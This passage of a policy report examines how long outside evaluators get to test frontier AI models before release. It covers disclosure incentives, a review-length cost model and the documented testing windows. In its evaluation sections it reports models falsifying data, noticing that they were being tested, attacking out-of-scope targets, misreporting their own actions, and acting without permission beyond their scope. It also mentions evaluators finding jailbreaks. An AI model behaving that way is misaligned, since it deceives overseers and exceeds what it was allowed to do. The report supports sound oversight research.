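If the seller announces "at least six apples", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to reveal the number.

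*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains how the argument works with many sellers. The company with the best news discloses it. Everyone then knows that the silent companies have something worse, so the company with the second-best news discloses its news too, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. Applied to AI, it suggests that a developer with good safety results would hand them over early, and that overseers should assume the worst about one that didn't.

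Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* and named a firm dealing with its regulator as one possible application. He explicitly assumed that the buyer can verify both the facts the seller reports and the statement "I have reported everything I know". An overseer can rarely verify that an AI company has reported everything it knows.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) explained why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the earnings themselves. In his explanation, investors can't be sure the manager has the information, so they can't tell whether silence means bad news or no news.

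In Grossman's apple example, suppose every number of apples is equally likely, but only half of sellers have counted theirs. A silent seller may have counted a low number or may not have counted at all. Buyers who consider both possibilities expect a silent seller's box to hold about 41 apples. A seller who has counted 30 therefore stays silent and is paid for about 41, while a seller who has counted 60 announces it.

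More generally, if a share *q* of sellers have counted, those with fewer apples than

100 × (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*

stay silent. The cutoff is 41 apples when half have counted, 24 when 90% have, and nine when 99% have. It reaches zero only when buyers are certain that every seller knows the number, so even a little doubt protects the worst sellers.

When a system card contains no result for a dangerous capability, outsiders can't be sure why. The company may never have run the test, may have run it on an earlier checkpoint, or may have disliked the result. The claim that a test isn't finished is most believable just before a launch, so a company that releases a model soon after its final checkpoint has a better excuse for missing results, whether or not it planned to use one.

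A short review also encourages a developer to choose what the overseer sees. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only a few of a seller's many pieces of information, the seller reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has ten safety scores and the overseer has time to check three. The developer submits a nine and two eights. A sensible overseer realises that the other seven scores are probably no higher than eight, but can't tell whether they are sevens or ones.

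The EU Code has good reason to require random samples, because a company that follows the rule can't pick its best examples. Officials still have to trust that the company listed every evaluation.

Developers may also keep quiet because they don't know what the audience wants to hear, an obstacle to unravelling that CLS Blue Sky Blog describes. A high score on a hacking test may attract a security company but alarm a regulator. When both will read the same system card, a developer may prefer to leave the score out.

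### How long should a review last?

None of these models gives the best length for a review. The calculation below is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and it uses numbers chosen for simplicity.

Let *p* be the chance that a model still has a serious flaw after the developer's own testing. If there is one, reviewers find it at a constant rate of *r* per day, so the chance that they have missed it after *t* days is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. A missed flaw causes harm *H*, and each day of delay costs *c*. The total expected cost of a review lasting *t* days is

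*C*(*t*) = *pH*e<sup>−*rt*</sup> + *ct*.

A longer review reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when one more day prevents exactly as much expected harm as it costs in delay:

*prH*e<sup>−*rt*</sup> = *c*.

Solving for *t* gives the best length,

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln(*prH*/*c*).

If *prH* is no greater than *c*, even the first day isn't worth the delay, and the best length is zero.

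If *p* = 0.05, *r* = 0.1, *H* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, the flaw would do as much damage as 1,000 days of delay. Review initially prevents harm at a rate of 5 per day, while delay does harm at a rate of 1 per day, so *t*\* = 10 × ln 5, or about 16 days.

| Length of review | Chance of finding an existing flaw | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0% | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
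| 5 days | 39% | 30.3 | 5 | 35.3 |
| 10 days | 63% | 18.4 | 10 | 28.4 |
| 16 days | 80% | 10.1 | 16 | 26.1 |
| 18 days | 83% | 8.3 | 18 | 26.3 |
| 20 days | 86% | 6.8 | 20 | 26.8 |
| 30 days | 95% | 2.5 | 30 | 32.5 |

Reviewing for a few days too long raises the total cost only slightly here. A 20-day review adds less than one unit compared with a 16-day review, while skipping the review nearly doubles the total. In the earlier example, the total cost was 35.3 for the five-day review the developer offered and 26.3 for the 18-day review it had to offer under the stricter default. An overseer that doesn't bear the full cost of delay might ask for more than 16 days. If it counted only two-thirds of that cost, it would want about 20.

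Now suppose the developer chooses the length of the review. It pays the whole cost of delay but bears only a fifth of the harm, and other people bear the rest. It therefore treats *H* as 200, which makes *prH*/*c* exactly 1, so its best choice is a review of zero days. Even a careful and honest company could reach this answer, because it bears a smaller share of the harm than of the cost of delay. If it bore half the harm, it would choose nine days.

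The best review length also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. It is 39 days if *H* is ten times larger, and zero if *p* is ten times smaller. Faster testing usually shortens the best review, which lasts about 12 days at a detection rate of 0.2 per day. But if reviewers are so slow that the rate is 0.02 or less, waiting for them isn't worthwhile.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful:

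- **Constant detection.** Reviewers need time to set up, and they tend to find the obvious flaws first. If the first five days produce nothing, the best review lasts 21 days instead of 16. If setting up takes more than about 24 days, it is better to skip the review.
- **A fixed model.** Further training can force reviewers to start again.
- **Findings that lead to action.** The formula assumes that finding a flaw prevents all of its harm, with no extra delay for the repair. If the developer acts on only half of the findings, the best review falls to nine days. If it acts on a fifth or fewer, a review isn't worth any delay.
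- **Harm that begins at release.** A review before launch can't prevent harm from earlier internal use. A developer may also be able to fix a flaw after release before it does much damage, which lowers *H*, but not if anyone can download the model's weights.

Drug regulators have worked under fixed review deadlines for decades, and their record is a better guide to the value of an extra day than invented numbers.

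### The case for letting developers choose

A developer could reasonably object that this understates the drawbacks of delay. Each day of delay can keep a useful product from many people and, if the new model is safer than the one it replaces, keeps the less safe model in use for longer. With *c* = 5 instead of 1, the best review length in the example is zero days, even for someone who counts all of the harm.

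Developers also have their own reasons to look for flaws. A serious accident would drive away customers and could bring lawsuits and fines, and their own staff are often the first to use a model. Grossman argued that a seller who can't prove a product's quality in advance can offer a warranty against a breakdown that everyone can see later. A company that has to pay for breakdowns has a reason to prevent them. In the example, a developer that paid for all the harm its model caused would choose the same 16-day review that society would.

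Someone has to set a date. Romer and Rosenthal worried about the power of whoever makes the proposal, but they noted that letting one party make it always produces a decision and seems to keep the effort of deciding low. If several overseers each wanted a different review period, they could delay a harmless model for months.

This argument is probably right for many models. In the example, another day of outside review isn't worth the delay if the developer's own testing has reduced the chance of a serious flaw to 1%.

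It is much weaker for the worst harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. If its owners can lose at most 200 units, they bear all of a harm of 200, a fifth of a harm of 1,000 and a fiftieth of a harm of 10,000. As the possible harm rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the review length that is best for society rises from 16 days to 39, while the length the developer would choose stays at zero.

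A developer may also overstate the cost of delay without meaning to. When customers move to a rival during a delay, the developer loses money that the rival gains, so part of its loss isn't a loss to society. A developer whose loss from delay was twice society's would choose nine days, even if it had to pay for all the harm.

The overseer also has to know that the chance of a flaw is 1% rather than 5%. Before release, the overseer's estimate depends largely on tests that the developer chose, ran and reported, and a developer whose model has a 5% chance of a flaw has a strong incentive to make that chance look like 1%.

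## The record of dates: time given to outside evaluators

Since September 2024, outside evaluators have typically had about a week with a frontier model before its release, according to the testing windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. METR had the longest dated window of any named evaluator, up to four weeks with GPT-5, though xAI reported giving unnamed evaluators more than five weeks. The public record covers only some evaluations, and it doesn't support the claim that testing time has collapsed across the industry.

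Most figures in the table come from miclchen, who quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Other sources support two of them. METR says it received GPT-5 four weeks before release, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, gives the same date as miclchen for UK AISI's first access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the last row comes from Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Rows marked "history" date from 2023 and 2024.

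| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (history) | Outside experts | Not stated; recruitment began about seven months before release | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 (history) | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 (history) | Red teamers | About ten weeks, inferred from start and release dates | miclchen |
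| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 (history) | METR | 12 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 (history) | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; first access 28 days before release | miclchen, METR |
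| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Two prompt-injection teams | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | First access 7 days before release | miclchen, Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
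| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least two to three days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | Ticong |

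The table has 16 evaluations with a usable length, from o1-mini to Astra. The median is seven days, whichever figures are used for o3 and GPT-5. Eleven of the 16 lasted eight days or less. The five longer ones were all of OpenAI models, and METR carried out four of them. Only METR's access to GPT-5 could have reached the EU Code's benchmark of 20 working days.

The table omits several important 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and Gemini 4 Argon, because their windows are unconfirmed. Outside evaluators may still have tested them. For example, the blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that UK AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it had a way in.

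It is also unclear why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Anthropic let the institute test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though that model was also restricted to selected US organisations. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which is generally available with more safeguards, so the missed test matters beyond the US organisations with access to Mythos 5.1.

### What the day counts leave out

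OpenAI's and METR's figures for the time given to evaluate o3 differ by almost a week, but they may describe the same period. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so OpenAI could have counted only working days while METR counted full weeks.

Counting working days instead of calendar days changes the comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. UK AISI started testing Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025. If its eight days of testing ran without a break, they ended the following Thursday and included six working days. Its three days with Opus 4.6 were all working days. On this count, the institute's testing time fell by half between the two models, a smaller drop than from eight days to three. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on Monday 24 November, so it would have had one full working day, a Friday, between the end of the institute's tests and the release.

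The end point varies too. The six days for o1-preview run from METR's first access to the end of its tests, while the 28 days for GPT-5 run to release. If both periods end at release, METR had nine days with o1-preview and 28 with GPT-5. If the GPT-5 period ends instead at METR's preliminary results, the comparison is six days to 22. Either way, METR had three to four times as long with GPT-5, rather than nearly five times.

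UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday and Anthropic released it the next Monday, which left five working days. Anthropic called this "fairly short notice". The dates are consistent with Charnock and colleagues' description of less than a week to evaluate the model.

Even when the number of days is correct, evaluators may have spent them on a different version of the model from the one released. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, split its eight days with GPT-5.5 between two checkpoints.

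Safeguards can change later still. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute therefore had no effective time with the safeguards that users would get, however long it spent on earlier versions.

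The number of days is also a poor measure of how much work people did. Some groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro worked on it full-time, while others spent one to three days a week on it. Five full-time testers do more work in three days (15 days' worth) than one tester does in five weeks at two days a week (ten days' worth). Microsoft's red team put more than 70 experts on GPT-5, so its "several weeks" could represent more labour than all the other windows in the table combined, or much less if most of those experts spent only an afternoon on it.

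Apollo's evaluation of Astra shows that more computing power can't fully make up for a short window. Apollo had high-volume access, with the model's reasoning visible for two of its three days. It ran one simulated research task 30,000 times, including 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Astra falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of the controls. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so in 36 of 100.

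Apollo found very low rates of misbehaviour in a large sample, but concluded that they weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Its testing window was limited, and Astra's reasoning often mentioned being tested, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Running the same test another 30,000 times would reduce the statistical error but wouldn't show how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. That requires designing new experiments. UK AISI had a similar problem. It had seen Astra attack out-of-scope targets in simulations but didn't know how far Astra's suspicion that they were simulations explained the attacks, and it was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI wrote up the results.

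The choice of test can matter more than the number of days evaluators get. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran a harder version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. If so, an extra month of testing with it would have made no difference. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI had released o3.

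### Reports that came late or never came

Everyone except the evaluators depends on what the company publishes. Several companies have released a system and published its safety report weeks later, or not at all. The gaps below are approximate.

| System | Release | First safety report | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | February 2025 | About three weeks | OpenAI promised a system card later and began with subscribers on its most expensive plan |
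| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | April 2025 | About three weeks | Google called the first release experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | No report | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 2025 | About six weeks | No public explanation known |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | No separate report | OpenAI had treated an earlier Pro version as the same model with more computing power |
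| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | No separate report | Same |

Deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, ran on o3 before OpenAI released that model separately. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI rated the model "medium" risk and promised the evidence later. For about three weeks, customers could use the tool while outsiders had the rating but not the results behind it.

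A gap of that length is about what the EU Code now allows, although the Code also requires an interim report. Grok 4's gap was twice as long. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its external evaluators had finished before the model was widely used inside the company, so unfinished outside testing doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Google's explanation is weak because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as any other, though the label may lower users' expectations of quality. The length of the gap depends on which document counts. Google published a first model card in April, but the more detailed report that Reed and colleagues examined came out on 27 June, about three months after the first release.

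OpenAI had a better argument for GPT-4.1. If a company has already tested a more capable model and found its risks acceptable, a full report on a weaker one may add little, and the EU Code makes a similar exception for some updates. But readers had to accept OpenAI's judgement that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the ways that matter for safety, which a page of test results would have let them check.

The "Pro" versions are harder to judge because it isn't obvious that they are separate models. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) say they noticed the missing cards after accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000. Without tools, Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, comparable to the score with tools of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out eight weeks later. Their best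 guess was that, for about two months, the strongest available model for some potentially dangerous biology tasks had no published safety tests.

Mahajan and the co-author later corrected part of their argument. Readers had pointed out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025, and that Pro versions are probably the ordinary model with a system on top that runs several attempts in parallel and picks the best. OpenAI had said in its GPT-5 card that results from the ordinary version were strong proxies for GPT-5 Pro, because Pro was the same model with more parallel computing. The two writers also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed catastrophic risks, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards.

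OpenAI's reasoning holds if its testers gave the ordinary model enough attempts and computing power to match what Pro can do. Otherwise, Pro could cross a threshold that the ordinary model had stayed under. OpenAI evidently saw this risk with GPT-5 Pro. It ran separate biology tests on Pro, explaining that extra computing could raise scores and that the model was already near the High threshold. The blog 4o4-AI reports that, for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it tests Pro separately "in certain cases" where the extra computing could materially affect the risks or safeguards.

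That is a sensible policy, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied it well to GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. They would need to know how hard testers had pushed the ordinary model, and Reed and colleagues found that none of the three system cards they examined gave full details of this. OpenAI could have settled most of the dispute with one sentence in each launch announcement saying whether it had tested Pro separately and why.

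A report published on time may still change later. OpenAI published the Astra card on release day, expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests six days later, and corrected some health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. Anyone who relied on the launch-day version had some wrong numbers and a less complete account of what the tests could show.

### Measuring time through disclosure

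*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. One item covers how long the relevant people, usually the company's safety teams, had to interpret the results before deployment. A report earns the minimum score for any statement about this and full credit for a rough number, such as a range of dates or a count of days.

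STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a company that gave its safety team two hours and said so would get full marks, while one that gave its team a month but wrote only that there had been "ample time" would not. Having to report "two hours" also gives a company a reason to allow more next time. McCaslin and colleagues say that a few hours or days suggests a hurried approach, but they set no minimum.

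Their model answer describes a much slower schedule than most in the table above. The imaginary company finishes its tests by 23 December, gives its evaluation team from 1 to 15 January to discuss them and make a recommendation, and releases the model on 25 January. That leaves 33 days between the last test and the launch, including ten after the recommendation. OpenAI had METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 for six days before launch.

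For an overseer, the bigger gap is that the item covers only the time that the company's chosen decision-makers had with the results. A company could score full marks even if every outside evaluator and regulator first saw them on launch day. A second question, about how long outsiders had, would fix this with very little extra work.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven that no report met: example questions, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. They had chosen companies that already disclosed more than most, so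 a wider sample would probably do worse.

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute recorded the longest continuous period that any external evaluator had with a model before deployment. The companies supplied many of the answers themselves in a survey.

| Company and model | Longest continuous access | Evaluators named | Outside tests finished before broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
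| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than two weeks, up to three | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three weeks, up to five | No | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Yes, one | Yes |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Nothing reported | No | Not stated |

The two longest periods, reported by xAI and Google DeepMind, are also the hardest to check. Neither company named its evaluators, so nobody can ask them whether they had five weeks. OpenAI reported a shorter period but named nine organisations, one of which, METR, published its full report. A ranking by length alone would put xAI first based on an answer that only xAI and its unnamed testers can confirm.

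Another problem with Google DeepMind's figure is that much of the outside testing apparently happened after the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testers used a version called "Preview 05-06", which suggests 6 May, about six weeks after Google first gave the public access to the model. The testing may well have come before the final version's general launch.

OpenAI answered that the longest continuous access to GPT-5 lasted no more than three weeks, so either METR lost access before launch or OpenAI counted only the time spent testing. OpenAI also said that outside testing ended after the model was in broad use inside the company. The outside results therefore came too late to prevent any harm that began with that internal use, even though no other named evaluator in the first table had a longer window than METR.

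Reporting only the maximum can also hide how little time most evaluators had. A company that gave one evaluator five weeks and nine others two days each would report "up to five weeks". The median, or a list of the time each evaluator had, would be more useful and no harder to compile.

### Is the time shrinking?

The most dramatic claims that outside evaluators are getting less time compare different things. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, reports a fall of more than 95%, from over six months for GPT-4 to less than a week for o3. But OpenAI's card for GPT-4 records when the company began recruiting outside experts, not how long any of them had the model. The o3 figure comes from the Financial Times, whose sources said testers got only days. METR had two to three weeks with o3. Both accounts of o3 can be true, since different testers get different amounts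 of time, but neither gives a percentage fall from GPT-4.

In the first table, the median window fell from 12 days for the seven evaluations of models released before September 2025 to seven days for the nine since then. This seems to be better evidence of a decline, but the mix of evaluators also changed. METR did six of the first seven evaluations and only one of the later nine. Its tests of long tasks take time, and most of the later evaluators were doing other kinds of work, so the median could have fallen even if every evaluator's own window had stayed the same.

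Comparing the same evaluator and developer over time avoids this problem. METR had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, two to three weeks with o3, at least three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time with OpenAI's models rose for a year, then fell to about twice the original six days. The drop may be harmless, since METR could reuse much of what it had built for GPT-5 three months earlier.

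UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models better fits the claim that evaluators are getting less time. The institute had five working days with Sonnet 4.5, about six with Opus 4.5, three with Opus 4.6 and none with Mythos 5.1. It had about 14 working days in total for the first three, which Anthropic released over a little more than four months. But four models are too few to establish a trend, especially since the institute also tested Mythos 5 and Opus 5 for periods that the table doesn't include. If it had two weeks with either of those models, the pattern would disappear.

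Missing figures could make evaluation windows look longer or shorter overall than they were. miclchen included only evaluations with a stated or approximate duration, and many companies give none. Anthropic looks bad in the table partly because it disclosed several short windows. A company that publishes "three working days" invites criticism that a competitor avoids by disclosing nothing, so the shortest windows may be the least likely to appear. Long windows can also be missing, because an evaluator with standing access to a company's models might never report a start date.

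The evidence therefore doesn't establish an industry-wide decline. It does indicate that a named outside evaluator usually gets about a week, and that none in the table has had more than two weeks with any model released since GPT-5, whether one counts calendar days or working days.

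## Cases where testing did or did not change a release

More time to test a model helps only if the findings can change what the company does with it. In the best-documented recent cases, developers delayed or cancelled a release because of their own tests. Findings from outside testers mostly led to fixes. OpenAI published some troubling findings from outside testers in GPT-6 Astra's system card and launched the model the same day. Most of this evidence comes from unhappy insiders or the companies themselves, so it does not reliably show how often each outcome happens.

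### Complaints about rushed tests

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks before the launch of GPT-4o that May. The company's leaders had already chosen the date, and before the tests began they had invited employees to celebrate the launch. A member of the team responsible told the paper that they finished the tests in one week, but that this was a bad way to work. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

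Outside red teamers had much more time to test GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it before they finished. They were still testing in late June, about six weeks after the launch, according to a system card passage quoted by miclchen.

A second week might have made the internal tests more careful, but nothing in the Post's account suggests that it would have changed the result. The staff's weak position seems to have mattered more than the short schedule. The leadership had already set a date and sent out party invitations, so acting on a bad test result would have meant reversing a decision that people were already celebrating.

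In a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025, eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions given extra training for a particular task, for misuse such as help with biological weapons. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, but it takes custom data, computing time and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. For example, the safety report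 for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

The other criticism was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept training them. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

OpenAI also said automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning, and said it documented its methods openly.

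Automation helps a lot when testers have only days, because software can run thousands of questions overnight. It helps less with fine-tuning, because somebody still has to collect the data and train the model. UK AISI also uses quick automated tests, but mainly to decide what to investigate further, because they give low confidence that testers have found the most a model can do.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, five days after the article appeared. More time and money would probably have changed the testing, because the sources named an experiment that OpenAI could have run but didn't. More independence would have made less difference, since some of the people complaining already worked inside the company but had no way to make anyone listen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. European and Californian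 rules now require some reporting, which should make a missing experiment easier to spot, though perhaps not until the day a model is released.

### An evaluator that declined to give an opinion

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because its testing window was short. Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January, then released the model on Thursday 5 February. Apollo would have had eight working days with the second checkpoint if it had kept access until launch, but it has indicated that its window was shorter, according to miclchen.

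Anthropic launched the model without Apollo's assessment. The company explained in its system card that Apollo would have needed to develop new experiments and expected this to take "a significant amount of time".

With more time, Apollo would very likely have given an assessment, because it said lack of time was the reason it did not. It is unclear whether an assessment would have changed the launch. Nothing published suggests that Apollo had found a serious problem, and Anthropic had no obligation to act on one.

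Apollo refused despite its interest in being invited back, which is a sign of independence. Anthropic deserves some credit too, for publishing a fact that made its own testing look incomplete. But the refusal only meant that Anthropic had to add a few sentences to a long document. If the law had required an outside assessment before launch, the same refusal would have stopped the release. Such a law would have given a small private organisation a great deal of power, and Anthropic a strong reason to pick a more accommodating evaluator next time.

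Seven months later, with GPT-6 Astra, Apollo instead gave OpenAI figures to publish, along with a warning about how little they showed. This gave readers more information, but one of the figures, a misbehaviour rate of 0.17%, is easy to quote without the warning.

### Flaws that companies fixed

Government testers have had their clearest success in finding specific weaknesses. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had reported to them, some in product security and others in safeguards against misuse. Both companies said they had made repairs, and OpenAI said it had fixed one pair of security flaws within a business day of hearing about them.

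Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described this work as collaborating with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is only partly true of the 2025 repairs, because CAISI did at least some of its testing on a product OpenAI had already released.

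The same announcement gives some evidence that safeguards are getting better. UK AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

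The companies made these repairs without being forced to, because a security flaw threatens a developer's customers and reputation, and a fix that takes a day is unlikely to delay a launch. The 2025 cases therefore provide little evidence of how a company would treat a finding that took three months to fix. More testing time would probably have turned up more flaws, since every system still had some, but a power to block the launch would have added little.

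Access can matter as much as time when testing safeguards. Before Astra's release, four private organisations tested its safeguards for OpenAI and found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip, or about 23 years of continuous use. In much of the internal testing, OpenAI's testers could also use the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. The outside groups could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, which customers can't see, but they had less access than OpenAI's own testers.

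Fixing a flaw does not prove that a model is safe. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too new for independent tests to serve as certification.

### When OpenAI held its own models back

OpenAI has changed its plans at least three times, either after running its own tests or to make time for them. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported that on 12 July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, postponed publishing the weights of a new model, planned for the following week, to allow for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. This was the second postponement, and the model came out in early August, about three weeks late. OpenAI delayed the release without an outside body asking it to. Caution makes particular sense in this case because the company can't take back weights once it has published them.

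The second case was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that after internal evaluations it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept a large training run for future versions on hold until 28 August, according to its own account of the preparations.

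Astra's release began on 3 September, 27 days after that announcement. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and only a small group of trusted testers got access to its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The tests therefore affected both when and how OpenAI released the model. OpenAI does not seem to have announced an earlier release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

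The result had consequences partly because OpenAI's framework already set out what a Critical rating would require, so its staff didn't need to win a new argument about safeguards during development.

OpenAI went further and shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It announced the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions.

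GPT-6.1 had also improved in a way customers would have liked. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early, but that it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. A company that measured only completed tasks might have counted this behaviour as progress. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it work through obstacles.

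The published accounts of this decision describe no role for outside evaluators. OpenAI had the model, the tests and the authority to cancel the launch, so it could stop the launch without giving outsiders more of any of these. Independent testing would have helped people check the explanation. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

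OpenAI also gave up less than the cancellation suggests, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for only 25 days and was still a new flagship to sell. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate the problem, retrain for better behaviour and keep the same base model for later versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out, which looks more like a postponement than an abandonment. A postponement can still be the right response to a bad test result if the company has fixed the problem. However, outsiders can't compare the two versions on the two tests, because the tests remain unnamed.

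### What OpenAI knew about Astra at launch

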